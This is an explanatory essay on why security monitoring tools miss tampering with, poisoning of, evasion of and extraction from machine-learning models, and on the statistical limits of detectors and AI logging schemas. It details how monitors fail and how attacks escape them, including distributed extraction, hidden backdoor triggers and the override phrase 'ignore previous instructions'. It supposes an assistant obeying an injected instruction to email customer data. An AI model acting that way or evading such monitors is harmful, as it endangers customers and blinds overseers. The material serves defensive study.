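# Why security monitoring tools miss what AI models do, and which model metrics would show it

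## What security monitoring records and what a model does

Security information and event management (SIEM) software is the main tool organisations use to watch their computer systems for intruders. Gartner analysts Mark Nicolett and Amrit Williams introduced the term in 2005. The software gathers the logs that servers, firewalls and applications produce, puts them into a common format, and raises an alert when a pattern in them suggests an attack. The people who read and respond to the alerts work in a security operations centre (SOC).

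Many of the same organisations also run machine-learning models to score payments, filter email or answer customers. An attacker or an ordinary fault can change a model's outputs without any noticeable change in the SIEM logs.

### One event in a SIEM

Suppose someone is guessing a bank employee's password. The login server logs the time, account, source address and result of each failed attempt. The firewall in front of the server logs the same connections. A program on each machine forwards these log entries to a central store.

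The two machines probably use different formats. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and other governments' agencies, gives the example of a field named "src_ip" in one log and "sourceAddress" in another. (SOAR platforms automate responses to alerts, such as cutting a machine off from the network.) The SIEM therefore splits every line into fields, gives equivalent fields the same name, and aligns the timestamps, since logs may come from different time zones.

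A rule can compare them only after that. A typical rule raises an alert on three or more failed logins within a minute from a single host. Correlation joins events from several sources, such as the failed logins, then a successful one from the same address, then a connection from that account to a database it has never used before. Any of these might be innocent alone. The alert goes to an analyst in the SOC, who looks up the account, perhaps phones the employee, and either closes the alert or opens an incident.

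Rules like this match known signs of intrusion. A SIEM can also flag departures from a baseline, which is a record of normal activity. The Australian Cyber Security Centre tells teams building a baseline to study installed software, account behaviour, network traffic and the communication between systems, and to expect this to take at least several weeks. If an intruder is already inside during those weeks, the team may record the intruder's activity as normal. The centre's suggested tests cover changes to Active Directory (Microsoft's directory of users and machines), traffic to suspicious domains and scanning of the network from within, all of which involve an account or machine doing something to another machine.

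The software can analyze only the fields that somebody chose to send it. Most vendors charge by the volume of logs, and too many low-value logs produce false alarms, so the guidance advises teams to extract only the fields that security analysis needs. It also warns that a failed query often returns no report, which staff may take to mean that there was nothing to report.

### What a model is

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a "parameterized function learned from data". A function turns an input into an output. The parameters are numbers inside the function that determine which output each input produces. A training algorithm sets them by fitting past examples, instead of a programmer writing the rule by hand.

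The running example is a fraud-scoring model at a European retail bank, profiled in *Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026). The paper calls the model "representative", so its figures are best read as typical of such systems. For each card payment, the model receives 87 features, which are numbers describing the transaction (amount, currency, type of merchant), its location relative to the cardholder's home, the device, and the cardholder's spending over the past hour, day and week. It returns a probability of fraud. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the bank either blocks the payment automatically or sends it to a human reviewer.

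The model contains 250 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, at most six questions deep. For each payment, every tree produces one number, and the model adds up the 250 numbers and converts the sum into a probability. A tree six questions deep has up to 64 endings, each with its own number, so the model holds up to 16,000 numbers. Someone could alter a few hundred of them without changing the program code. The model would run at the same speed and use the same memory, but some payments would get different scores.

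The model is one part of a working system, which Naveed and colleagues divide into five layers. Preprocessing collects raw data and computes the features. Inference computes a score from those features, and includes the choice of model version. An agentic layer exists only where a generative model plans steps and uses tools, so the fraud model has none, though a customer-service assistant at the same bank might. Serving infrastructure is the processors, network and storage that the other layers run on. The application layer acts on the score, for example by blocking a payment.

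*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a live system with the same structure at the payments company Ant International. Every card payment triggers one scoring request. A feature platform assembles the inputs, a model service computes the risk score, and a strategy platform combines the score with business rules to reach a decision. The model service takes 47 milliseconds on average, and the whole sequence must finish within 250 milliseconds.

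Conventional monitoring covers the infrastructure well. Engineers have long measured latency, availability, throughput and error rates, and a crashed server shows up in all of them. But a model with bad parameters or corrupted features still returns a valid number on time. Naveed and colleagues call such cases silent failures because they produce no software error.

### Two records of one request

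When the bank's payment gateway asks the model for a score, the server might log this:

`14:02:07  payment-gateway  status 200  40 ms  512 bytes`

The log line gives the time, the account that made the request, a status code, how long the answer took and how large it was. Status 200, the web's code for success, means here that the service returned an answer. The code would be the same for any score between 0 and 1. The size would also be the same if the service writes every score with the same number of digits.

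The table below uses invented values to compare that line with a fuller record of the same payment, scored once by the bank's proper model and once by a tampered version.

| | Proper model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Request log | 200, 40 ms, 512 bytes | 200, 40 ms, 512 bytes |
| Features | €430, new device, six purchases in the past hour | €430, new device, six purchases in the past hour |
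| Model version | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Score | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| What drove the score | New device and rapid spending, both upward | Merchant type, strongly downward |
| Decision | Blocked | Approved |

Filling in the row on what drove the score requires a separate method. Mestre and colleagues recommend SHAP, which divides the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction among the features. Each feature's share can be positive or negative. For tree models, the calculation is exact and takes under 50 milliseconds, which is fast enough to run on every payment.

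Models with similar request logs can differ widely in how much fraud they find, as a trial at Ant International suggests. For eight weeks in 2026, the company ran three fraud models side by side on randomly assigned payments without letting any of them intervene. Han and colleagues then measured how much of the confirmed fraud fell within the 0.5% of payments each model ranked riskiest. The share was 7.39% for the oldest model and 29.79% for the newest. The models may well have differed in speed, but nothing else in a log line like the one above would show this fourfold difference. Counting blocked payments would not help much either, because in the next phase, when the models made real decisions, each was limited to intervening on 0.5% of payments, however well it ranked them.

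The missing fields may still be recorded elsewhere. The banking system in *A High-Recall Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning Framework* (2026) logs its fraud predictions and decisions in the transaction database, where auditors and engineers can find them. A SIEM could in principle take in the same data. For the bank's model, with 87 features for each of 4.2 million daily payments, it would have to take in about 365 million values a day, and someone would still have to write rules to interpret them.

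### Attacks on models

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a standard vocabulary for attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. Four of its terms recur throughout this subject.

Evasion means changing an input, often only slightly, so that a deployed model misclassifies it. A thief evades the fraud model by learning which amounts and merchants keep the score low and shopping accordingly. An attacker can work by trial and error without knowing anything about a model's internals, and recent techniques usually need fewer than 1,000 queries, the number the bank's model handles in about twenty seconds.

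In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data. A fraud ring might run hundreds of cards through small, undisputed purchases so that the model learns to treat such cards as safe when it is next retrained. Some poisoning degrades the model's performance overall. Other kinds change its output only for a few chosen cases, or only when the input contains a trigger that the attacker planted (a backdoor). An attacker with direct access to the model's parameters may change them instead of the data, which is called model poisoning.

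Model extraction means copying a model through its answers. Vassilev and colleagues define it broadly, as obtaining details of a model's design or parameters. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the form that matters most to companies selling access to language models, in which a customer with "legitimate access" probes the model systematically and trains a new one on the results. Security monitoring has no break-in to detect because the account and the traffic are both genuine.

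Prompt injection is an attack on language models. An application combines its designer's instructions with text from a less trusted source, and an attacker hides instructions in that text. The fraud model is immune because its only inputs are numbers, but an assistant that summarises customers' complaints for the fraud team would be vulnerable.

### Shifts, and why their cause is hard to read

A model can also go wrong with no attacker anywhere, because the world moves away from the data it learned from. Write *X* for the features of a payment, *Y* for the correct answer (fraud or not) and *f* for the model. Three things can then change over time:

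- Input drift is a change in *P(X)*, how often each kind of payment occurs. December shopping is enough to cause it.
- Prediction drift is a change in *P(f(X))*, how often the model gives each score.
- Concept drift is a change in *P(Y | X)*, the chance that a payment with given features is fraudulent. It happens when criminals take up a pattern of spending that used to be harmless.

As long as *f* stays fixed, the distribution of scores depends only on the distribution of inputs. If the scores shift by more than chance variation would explain and the inputs have not, the model itself has changed, and the bank should find out who changed it. Concept drift is harder to detect because it can leave both inputs and scores unchanged, in which case only the correct answers reveal it. For card fraud, these labels come from disputes and investigations after the payment, and Leest, Gerostathopoulos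 and colleagues (2025) note in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* that teams often lack such labels when they need them.

Suppose the share of payments the model blocks falls by a third in a week. A fraud ring may have poisoned the data used in the last retraining, or a currency feed may have broken so that every foreign amount now reads as zero. A large new merchant may also have brought in a lot of safe business, or the police may have arrested a fraudster. Leest and colleagues point out that such changes come from both internal faults and outside events, and that neither the source nor the size of a change shows whether anyone should intervene.

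Vassilev and colleagues define the scope of their taxonomy by cause. They exclude faults such as plain inaccuracy and assign attacks on the platform that hosts a model to traditional cybersecurity. A SIEM should detect these platform attacks well, because an intruder who logs in to the server and overwrites the model file leaves a record of the login and the file change, and rules exist for both. Classifying by cause suits a taxonomy, but a monitoring team has to work from the symptom back to the cause. Poisoning that degrades a whole model usually lowers its measured accuracy, and so does a broken currency feed, so a drop in accuracy doesn't identify the cause.

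### Error rates

Any detector, whether it looks for fraud or for attacks on the fraud model, misses some real cases and flags some normal ones. The true positive rate is the share of real cases that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of normal cases that it flags.

The profile by Mestre and colleagues has enough numbers to work these out. About 0.08% of the 4.2 million daily payments are fraudulent, which makes 3,360. The model's true positive rate (its "recall") is 0.83, so it flags about 2,790 of them and misses 570. Its precision, the share of flagged payments that really are fraudulent, is 0.71, so the 2,790 correct flags come with about 1,140 wrong ones. Spread over nearly 4.2 million honest payments, that is a false positive rate of 0.027%, or one in 3,700. (This assumes that the model does as well on live payments as it did on its test data.)

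The rate has to be that low because fraud is so rare. With a false positive rate of 1% and the same recall, the model would flag about 42,000 legitimate payments a day, and only about 6% of its flags would be right. A monitor that checked every request for signs of attack would have the same problem, probably with far fewer real cases to find. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says security teams that get so many false alerts suffer "alert fatigue" and miss real incidents or get to them late.

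## What can be inferred from logs: the theoretical limits

A detector can catch attacks while keeping false alerts rare only if its input differs between attacks and normal operation. If a tampered model produces exactly the same log lines as the untampered one, no rule or statistic applied to those lines can distinguish the two. A standard result in statistics extends this limit to cases where tampering changes the logs only slightly.

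### The total variation bound

Let *L* be whatever the detector reads, whether one log line or a whole day's logs. *L* has distribution *P₀* while the model behaves normally and *P₁* once someone has altered the model. The total variation distance (TV) between *P₀* and *P₁* is the largest difference, over all possible sets of logs, between the probabilities they give to the same set. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no log can occur under both.

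For any detector that reads only *L*:

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(*P₀*, *P₁*)

The bound follows from the definition of total variation distance (TV). A detector raises an alert on some set *A* of logs, so its true positive rate is *P₁(A)* and its false positive rate is *P₀(A)*. TV is the largest value of *P₁(A)* − *P₀(A)* over all sets, so no detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) states the bound in this form. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) traces it to Le Cam's lemma, by which the smallest possible sum of the miss rate and the false positive rate is 1 − TV.

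The bound holds for a SIEM rule, an anomaly detector or a language model that reads logs, because the proof does not depend on how the detector works. If the detector also uses a baseline, the baseline counts as part of *L*.

When TV is 0, the true positive rate cannot exceed the false positive rate, so an alert is no more likely for an altered model than for a normal one. The request log of the bank's fraud model is close to this case.

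Suppose the distance is 0.02 and the security team tolerates a false positive rate of 1%. The detector can catch at most 3% of altered events. It would reach that limit if, for example, timeouts made up 1% of normal responses and 3% of altered ones, and it raised an alert on every timeout. With most logs, it will catch less. If slow responses rise from 10% to 12%, the distance is again 0.02, but an alert on every slow response would have a false positive rate of 10%. To reduce that to 1%, the team would have to raise alerts on only one in ten slow responses, chosen at random, and would catch 1.2% of altered events.

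The same arithmetic comes up in disputes over detectors of AI-written text. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) considers a student whose writing is at distance 0.05 from a language model's. If the university requires a false positive rate below 1% for every student, its detector can catch at most 6% of AI-written essays.

Adding a field to a log can increase the distance but never reduce it, while dropping or rounding a field can reduce it but never increase it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives an example of how useful one extra number can be. It describes hourly requests to 189 commercial language-model endpoints over more than four months. Each request asked for a single token (a word or piece of a word) and its log-probability, a measure of how likely the model thought that token was. The log-probabilities pointed to 37 suspected model changes on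 29 endpoints. An ordinary request log would have shown a successful one-token answer every time. The changes are unconfirmed because the two providers whose replies the paper reports would not share details.

### Detectors that fall short of the bound

A high TV only means that some detector could work. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) measured how much of the available signal language models use when they act as monitors. Each monitor read one exchange in which an assistant stated a customer's personal detail, and had to decide whether the detail had leaked from another customer. Xu set the TV exactly by choosing what share of the leaks had the wrong type of value, such as a blood group in place of an address.

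At distance 0, all nine models performed at chance, which is the best possible result. At distance 1, a 20-line program that checked the type of value was right every time, while the models averaged 60.9% (chance is 50%). When Xu told the models what to check, their average rose by 25 points to 83.8%. Xu therefore divides a monitor's shortfall into three parts: the part no monitor could avoid, the part due to missing knowledge, and the part due to signal the monitor had but did not use.

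Cao and colleagues found a similar shortfall in runtime checks. They had AI agents write programs for five kinds of task, along with checks meant to detect problems, and then changed the environment so that many of the programs failed. In four of the five tasks, the checks written by OpenAI's Codex missed between 52% and 89% of the failures. In the task of adding and removing servers for a simulated online service, the checks missed 64%, but a general monitor that had learned the usual ranges of the recorded variables from 20 normal runs missed none.

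In an arcade game, adding checks on randomly chosen relations between recorded variables reduced misses from 51% with one added relation to under 4% with 32. The records therefore held the evidence, but the checks had examined too little of it. A lack of SIEM alerts is likewise weak evidence that the logs contain nothing suspicious, because the right rule may not exist.

The general monitor missed 61% of failures in a task built on office-style applications, where the changes affected formats and identities that it did not record. In the server task, it raised false alarms in 52% of the cases where the environment had changed but the program still worked.

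### Behaviour that leaks into infrastructure logs

Whether logs change when a model changes is an empirical question, and for language models they often do. Unlike the fraud model, a language model writes answers of varying length, one token at a time, so what it writes affects the size, duration and cost of each response.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) showed that these traces can reveal a conversation's topic even through encryption. Standard web encryption hides a message's content but adds only a small constant to its size. They recorded the sizes and timings of encrypted packets from 28 commercial language models and trained classifiers to recognise conversations about the legality of money laundering. For 17 of the models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a combined measure of precision and recall. Earlier work they summarise found that total response time can reveal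 the language of a translation, because some languages need more tokens.

Traffic can also reveal which model is answering. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) found that patterns in encrypted traffic reliably distinguished 10 openly available models. If someone replaced a company's assistant with a different model, a network sensor might well detect the change.

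These results weaken the claim that infrastructure data reveals nothing about a model's behaviour, but they don't show that an ordinary SIEM could monitor it. Both studies needed the sizes and timings of individual packets, whereas a log with one line per request keeps only totals. The classifiers also needed labelled examples of what they were looking for, and security teams rarely have examples of tampering before it happens. The traffic benchmark could not separate the time a model spent generating tokens from delays in the serving system, so a busier processor might be mistaken for a different model.

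### Adding up many events

A difference too small to see in one event may become obvious over thousands. If the distance between normal and altered events is *τ* for one event, it is at most 1 − (1 − *τ*)ⁿ for *n* independent events, which is never more than *nτ*. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves this by pairing each normal event with an altered one that differs from it with probability *τ*. All *n* pairs match with probability (1 − *τ*)ⁿ, and when they do, the two sets of events are identical and there is no difference to detect.

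If the distance is 0.02 per event, the distance over ten events is at most 0.18. Catching 90% of alterations with a 1% false positive rate requires a distance of at least 0.89, and therefore at least 110 such events, whatever method the detector uses.

The actual number is often much larger. In the log where slow responses rise from 10% to 12%, a normal model produces about 1,000 slow responses over 10,000 requests, which the bank receives in under four minutes. An altered model produces about 1,200. The normal count exceeds 1,070 by chance only about 1% of the time, so an alert at 1,070 would catch the alteration more than 99.9% of the time. A rule that judged each response separately caught 1.2% of altered responses at the same false positive rate.

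For differences of this kind, the number of events needed grows with 1/*τ*², so halving the difference requires four times as many events. This rate follows from the proof in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), and Xu also derives it.

So a SIEM that tracks hourly averages may detect a change that its per-event rules miss, but it would not show which requests were affected or why responses became slower. The calculation also assumes that events are independent and that normal behaviour stays the same, and real traffic rarely meets these assumptions. If the normal share of slow responses drifts between 8% and 13% from week to week, a rise to 12% is weak evidence of a change, however many requests the team counts.

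Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, found this problem in real chat traffic. Alert thresholds were set once, on early weeks, for a false alarm rate of 1%, but alerts went off in 12% of later weeks that contained no attack. Khilar also warns against counting overlapping evidence as independent. Another test gave no false alarms in 960 samples of traffic, but the samples came from only 24 weeks, so the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 12%. Treating all 960 samples as independent would wrongly put it below 0.3%.

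Khilar studied model extraction spread over many accounts, each of which looks ordinary. Tests on single accounts caught at most 1% of simulated campaigns built from a set of mathematics problems, while a test on groups of accounts caught 93%. This again shows the advantage of aggregates, though the setting made detection easier because the attacker controlled at least 14% of the accounts.

Even group tests fail if honest users sometimes behave just as the attacker does. Suppose a company's own evaluation team sends the same kind of queries as an attacker in a share *π* of weeks. A test that detects the attack with probability *p* also flags the evaluation team with probability *p*, so its false alarm rate is at least *π* × *p*. If the team is active in 5% of weeks and the false alarm rate can be at most 1%, no test can catch more than 20% of attacks. Khilar shows that a persistent campaign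 can eventually be detected if the attack differs slightly from honest use, but detection takes longer as the difference shrinks.

Cryptography suggests a stricter limit for some targets. According to *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025), "covert learning" has applications to undetectable model stealing but is useful only for functions that are hard to learn from random examples.

### Two worlds with identical model metrics

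Logging the model's inputs and predictions as well would expose the altered fraud model from the earlier example, but it would not show whether the model's predictions are correct. Imagine two versions of the same week at the bank, with the same million payments and the same unaltered model.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Payments the model flags | 1,000 | 1,000 |
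| Flagged payments that are fraudulent | 700 | 100 |
| Fraudulent payments the model misses | 300 | 900 |
| Share of fraud caught | 70% | 10% |

In world B, criminals have moved to a pattern of spending that the model scores as safe, and the customers who used to spend that way have moved to the pattern it flags. Each payment has the same features and score in both worlds. Its feature attributions and activations are also the same, because they depend only on the input and the model. The total variation distance between the two sets of records is therefore 0, and no detector that reads them can distinguish the worlds better than chance.

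Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general limit on estimating a model's accuracy on new data. Suppose an analyst perfectly knows the old distribution of inputs and correct answers, and the new distribution of inputs. Without assumptions about the model, the analyst can work out its new accuracy if and only if that knowledge, together with assumptions about how the data changed, leaves only one possible *P(Y | X)*, the probability of each answer for each input, in the new data. Working out the accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible model for the new data.

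Two common assumptions can lead to different answers from the same data. Suppose 100 of last month's 1,000 payments were fraudulent. Criminals used a new device for 80 of those 100, and honest customers used one for 180 of the other 900. A model that flags every payment from a new device was wrong about 200 payments, or 20%. This month, the share of payments from new devices rises from 26% to 38%.

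Each kind of payment may be as risky as before, with only the mix changed ("covariate shift"), in which case the model's error rate is 28%. Alternatively, criminals and honest customers may each behave as before, but with more criminals among them ("label shift"). Fraud has then tripled to 30% of payments, and the error rate is still 20%. The input data fit both explanations equally well. Garg and colleagues give a continuous version of this example and conclude that any method that estimates the error rate correctly under one assumption must be wrong under the other.

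Estimates of accuracy without labels can still be useful, and the method Garg and colleagues propose did well in their own tests. But their result means that every such estimate depends on an assumption the unlabelled data cannot confirm. For example, *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) offers a provable guarantee only under certain assumptions about how the distribution changes.

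A few labels can distinguish world A from world B, even though a million unlabelled payments cannot. If the bank investigates 20 randomly chosen flagged payments, it should find about 14 frauds in world A and two in world B. Measuring missed fraud takes far more labels because fraud is rare among unflagged payments, at about 0.03% in world A and 0.09% in world B. A random sample of 20,000 unflagged payments would contain roughly 6 frauds in world A and 18 in world B. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines labelled and unlabelled data, using the model's predictions as provisional labels and a small set of true labels to correct the resulting bias.

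### Inputs designed to deceive

Logging every input also lets a detector look for the slightly changed inputs that attackers use for evasion. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that detecting such inputs and classifying them correctly are equivalent problems, apart from computing time and a factor of two in the size of the change. Many researchers had assumed that detection would be easier.

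Suppose a detector handles every change up to size *ε*, meaning that it either rejects the changed input or classifies it correctly. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that never rejects anything and withstands changes up to *ε*/2:

1. Run the detector on the changed input. If it gives an answer, use that answer.
2. If it rejects the input, search all inputs within *ε*/2 for one that it accepts, and use the answer it gives there.

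The search must succeed, because the original input lies within *ε*/2 of the changed input and the detector accepts it. Any accepted input the search finds is also within *ε*/2 of the changed input, and so within *ε* of the original, where the detector never gives a wrong answer. A matching argument constructs a detector from a classifier.

The proof can be used to check claims that sound too good. Tramèr took 14 published detectors and found that the results for 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than any then known. One detector's reported accuracy of 75% on a standard set of small images implied a classifier with 75% accuracy, when the best known reached 30%. The usual reason for such results was that researchers had tested their detectors on fixed attacks, not on attackers who adapted to the detector. The results could still be right if slow classifiers can be more robust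 than fast ones, and Tramèr concedes that nobody knows whether they can. The proof does not show that detection is impossible, and its search would take far too long to produce a better classifier in practice. It also requires a proper measure of distance between inputs, which some attacks (such as a sticker placed on an object) do not have.

Backdoors are even harder to find from inputs alone. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* defines a formal game in which the attacker's trigger is drawn at random from normal inputs. A detector that reads only the inputs can therefore do no better than chance at recognizing the trigger, so the defender has to examine the model as well.

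Testing the model with sample inputs can also fail to find a trigger. If a trigger appears in one test input in 1,000, Srivastava calculates that a tester needs 2,996 random queries to hit it with 95% probability. An attacker can also build a trigger that no efficient tester could find without a secret key, even by choosing each query freely. This result depends on standard cryptographic assumptions and requires that the tester cannot run the trigger check outside the model. A probe that reads the model's activations could get around both obstacles, but Srivastava's calculation assumes the probe already works better than chance.

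### When attacks are rare

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 10 are attacks. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones each day, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this point about network intrusions and concluded that the false alarm rate, more than the detection rate, limits how well such a system performs. For half the alerts to be real in the example above, the detector could raise only 9 false alerts a day, a false positive rate of about 0.0009%, or one in 111,000. By the total variation bound, the detector would then need a distance of almost 0.9 for a single request to keep its 90% detection rate. With a distance of 0.02, it would catch at most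 2% of attacks, or one every five days.

One remedy is to wait for evidence to accumulate. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" instead of responding to every signal. Judging accounts instead of requests has a similar effect. If the million requests come from 20,000 accounts and one account sends all 10 attacks, a detector with the same error rates raises about 20 false alerts a day and has a 90% chance of catching the attacker. But if the attacker spreads the attacks across ten accounts, each contains only one hostile request among about fifty, and a 90% detection rate would be hard to maintain.

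## What log formats and security guidance include

The fields in a SIEM's records depend largely on a schema, a published list of field names with the type and meaning of each. A company can log something the schema doesn't cover under its own field name, but a vendor's ready-made rules are unlikely to check that field. Schemas are therefore good evidence of what an ordinary SOC can see, though a particular company may record more or less.

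Three log formats matter most here. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is an open standard for security events. The Elastic Common Schema belongs to Elastic, which sells search and SIEM software. OpenTelemetry is an open project that standardises the telemetry engineers use to keep software running. It isn't a security project, but Elastic bases its AI fields on OpenTelemetry's. OCSF's maintainers have also begun working with OpenTelemetry's, according to *Future Proofing the Foundation for AI Ready Security Operations*.

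### Fields for AI in current schemas

OCSF gained its AI fields in version 1.8.0, released in March 2026. They form a "profile", an add-on to existing event types such as a service call, a database query or a process start. One part of the profile identifies the model by provider, name, identifier and version, and the other describes the exchange. According to lmodel's *MessageContext*, a public rendering of the schema, the exchange part contains the application, the service, the AI's role (such as retrieving information or executing a tool) and the number of tokens in the prompt and the response. Tenzir's *AI Operation*, another published copy, marks the model part as recommended and the exchange part as optional.

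Neither part has a field for the text. An OCSF record could show that a bank's customer-service assistant received 900 tokens and returned 40, but not that those 900 tokens included an instruction to email a customer's details to a stranger.

OpenTelemetry has fields for text, but they are off unless a developer turns them on. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* assigns each field a requirement level. (A span is the record of one operation, such as a call to a model.) The type of operation and the provider are required, and the name of the requested model is required if available. The name of the model that answered, the token counts, the reason the model stopped writing and the name of any tool called are recommended. Prompts, responses, the designer's instructions, and the arguments and results of tool calls are opt-in.

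OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines a separate event for evaluation scores, such as those a second model gives the assistant's answers. The event includes the name of the test, a score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", and an explanation. The scores have no common scale. A 1 could mean "relevant" from one evaluator and "not relevant" from another, so each evaluator needs its own threshold.

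Elastic is partway between the two. The published edition of its *Gen AI fields* covers models, tokens, settings and tool names, but no text. A preview edition adds six fields for instructions, prompts, responses, tool definitions, tool arguments and tool results. Elastic's release notes list the original AI fields as a beta addition in version 9.1.0, but do not list the six new ones in any version through 9.5.0.

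Microsoft has a fourth schema, at version 0.1.0, for events from AI agents in its SIEM, Sentinel. The mandatory fields are a count, start and end times, the product, the vendor, and the schema's name and version, so a record can be valid without identifying a model.

| | OCSF (AI profile) | Elastic | OpenTelemetry | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model name | Yes | Beta | Required if available | Optional |
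| Model version | Recommended | Only as part of the name | Only as part of the name | No field |
| Token counts | Optional | Beta | Recommended | Optional |
| Prompt and response text | No field | Preview edition only | Opt-in | No dedicated field |
| Tool name | No field | Beta | Recommended | Optional |
| Tool arguments and results | No field | Preview edition only | Opt-in | No dedicated field |
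| Evaluation score | No field | No field | Separate event | No field |
| Drift, feature attributions, activations | No field | No field | No field | No field |

The bank's fraud model fits none of these schemas well. OCSF could record its name and version, but the other AI fields are designed for generative models that read and write tokens, so they have no place for 87 features and a probability of fraud. Even for language models, OpenTelemetry's record of a model call has no field for log-probabilities, which can indicate a change of model.

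The schemas are also still changing. OpenTelemetry moved its AI conventions to their own repository in June 2026, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) found that the repository had no official release by late August.

### What a rule could match

Suppose the bank's assistant runs on an outside company's model, and the bank logs every field that OpenTelemetry requires or recommends, but none that are opt-in. Its SOC could write at least three useful rules:

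- Raise an alert if the model that answered is not the model requested.
- Raise an alert if the assistant uses a tool that is not on an approved list.
- Raise an alert if an account uses ten times its usual number of tokens.

The first rule would catch a substitute model reported under its own name, but not a changed model that keeps its old name, because the bank's software would normally copy the name from the provider's reply. The provider field is also only a best guess. OpenTelemetry warns that it "may differ from the actual model provider", because several companies offer their models through the same interface.

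The second rule would miss an approved tool used for a bad purpose. If the assistant may send email, the log records the same tool name whether it sends an honest reply or follows a hostile instruction to send a customer's details to a new address. The address is in the tool call's arguments, which are logged only if the operator opts in. The third rule would catch a clumsy attempt at model extraction, but not one spread over many accounts.

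Turning on the text fields would allow rules that search for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", though attackers can rephrase. In the proposal by susan-shu-c (2025), in *[RFC 0052] Update additional GenAI fields*, Elastic's developers chose to store prompts in a "flattened" format, which makes all the values in a conversation searchable but loses the link between each speaker and what that speaker wrote. A search can find conversations that contain both a user's message and the suspicious phrase, but it can't require that the user wrote the phrase. The phrase might equally have come from a web page the assistant read, which would suggest prompt injection, or from the assistant itself while explaining what prompt injection is. An automatic rule could not tell these apart, though an analyst who opens the full record should be able to.

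Rules also depend on field names staying the same. The same proposal renames Elastic's provider field from "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name", following a change in OpenTelemetry. A rule that looks for the old name in new records would find nothing and raise no error. OpenTelemetry's guidance is that existing software should not switch to newer conventions by default, so two applications at the same company could use different names for years. Microsoft's agent schema has no fixed list of event types, because agents can do so many different things, so a rule for one platform's tool calls may miss another's.

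Sampling can remove all evidence of an attack. Engineers who use telemetry to find slow or broken services often keep only a fraction of it. If they keep a random 1% of requests, and 10 of the day's million requests are attacks, they have about a 90% chance of keeping none of the attacks.

### What guidance tells organisations to record

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an open project under the standards body OASIS. Its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) calls for far more data than these schemas collect by default. The framework's baseline includes "Input/output logging for all interactions", but under OpenTelemetry's rules, software "SHOULD NOT capture" inputs and outputs "by default". A company that installs standard telemetry without changing the settings will therefore fall short of CoSAI's baseline.

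CoSAI lists twelve attributes it considers essential for detecting threats. Six are fairly easy to get from ordinary logs or the AI fields above: the time, the identity of the user or machine, the model's name and version, token use, response time, and an identifier that links related events. Four need the opt-in fields, at least in part: the prompt, the response, the documents retrieved and the tool calls. The last two, a confidence score and "drift metrics", have no field in any of the four schemas.

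By "confidence score", CoSAI means the model's own confidence in its output, so an evaluation score, which something else assigns to the output afterwards, can't replace it. It is also unclear how a SOC should use the confidence score. CoSAI says that very low confidence can be a sign of adversarial influence, and that unusually high confidence on manipulated inputs could reveal evasion. But an analyst who already knows that an input was manipulated doesn't need the score to detect it. Without that knowledge, the analyst has to treat both high and low values as suspicious.

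Drift is harder to log. A single payment has an amount and a score, but drift can only be measured between two groups of payments. To fill in a drift field, someone must choose a period, a baseline and a measure of difference. CoSAI's monitoring chapter specifies none of these, though it does say that drift can have innocent causes as well as hostile ones.

The framework covers only language models, systems that retrieve documents for them, and agents. This again leaves out the fraud model, even though some of CoSAI's own examples of incidents involve other kinds of model, such as one in a self-driving car that misreads a road sign. Feature attributions and activations are not on the list of twelve. CoSAI does acknowledge that its advice on forensic records describes what to expect "when there are no constraints", and it tells organisations to decide at the design stage how much data they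 can keep.

It also gives a good reason to keep the actual responses. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so an investigator who has only the prompt can't reliably reproduce what the model wrote during an incident.

*ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American research organisation MITRE still updates, has a wider scope. In its July 2026 version, many techniques carry labels for the kinds of system they apply to, including "Predictive AI", which would cover the fraud model. *ATLAS* also directly describes the problem of normal-looking records. Under "Impact", the stage at which attackers do their damage, it notes that business processes "can look fine" even when they have been altered to benefit the attackers.

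ATLAS shows that some parts of an attack leave no record with the defender. Attackers may train a copy of the target model on their own computers and use it to design inputs that fool the original. MITRE says this work is difficult to mitigate because some of it happens offline. The defender may see nothing until the finished input arrives as one ordinary request.

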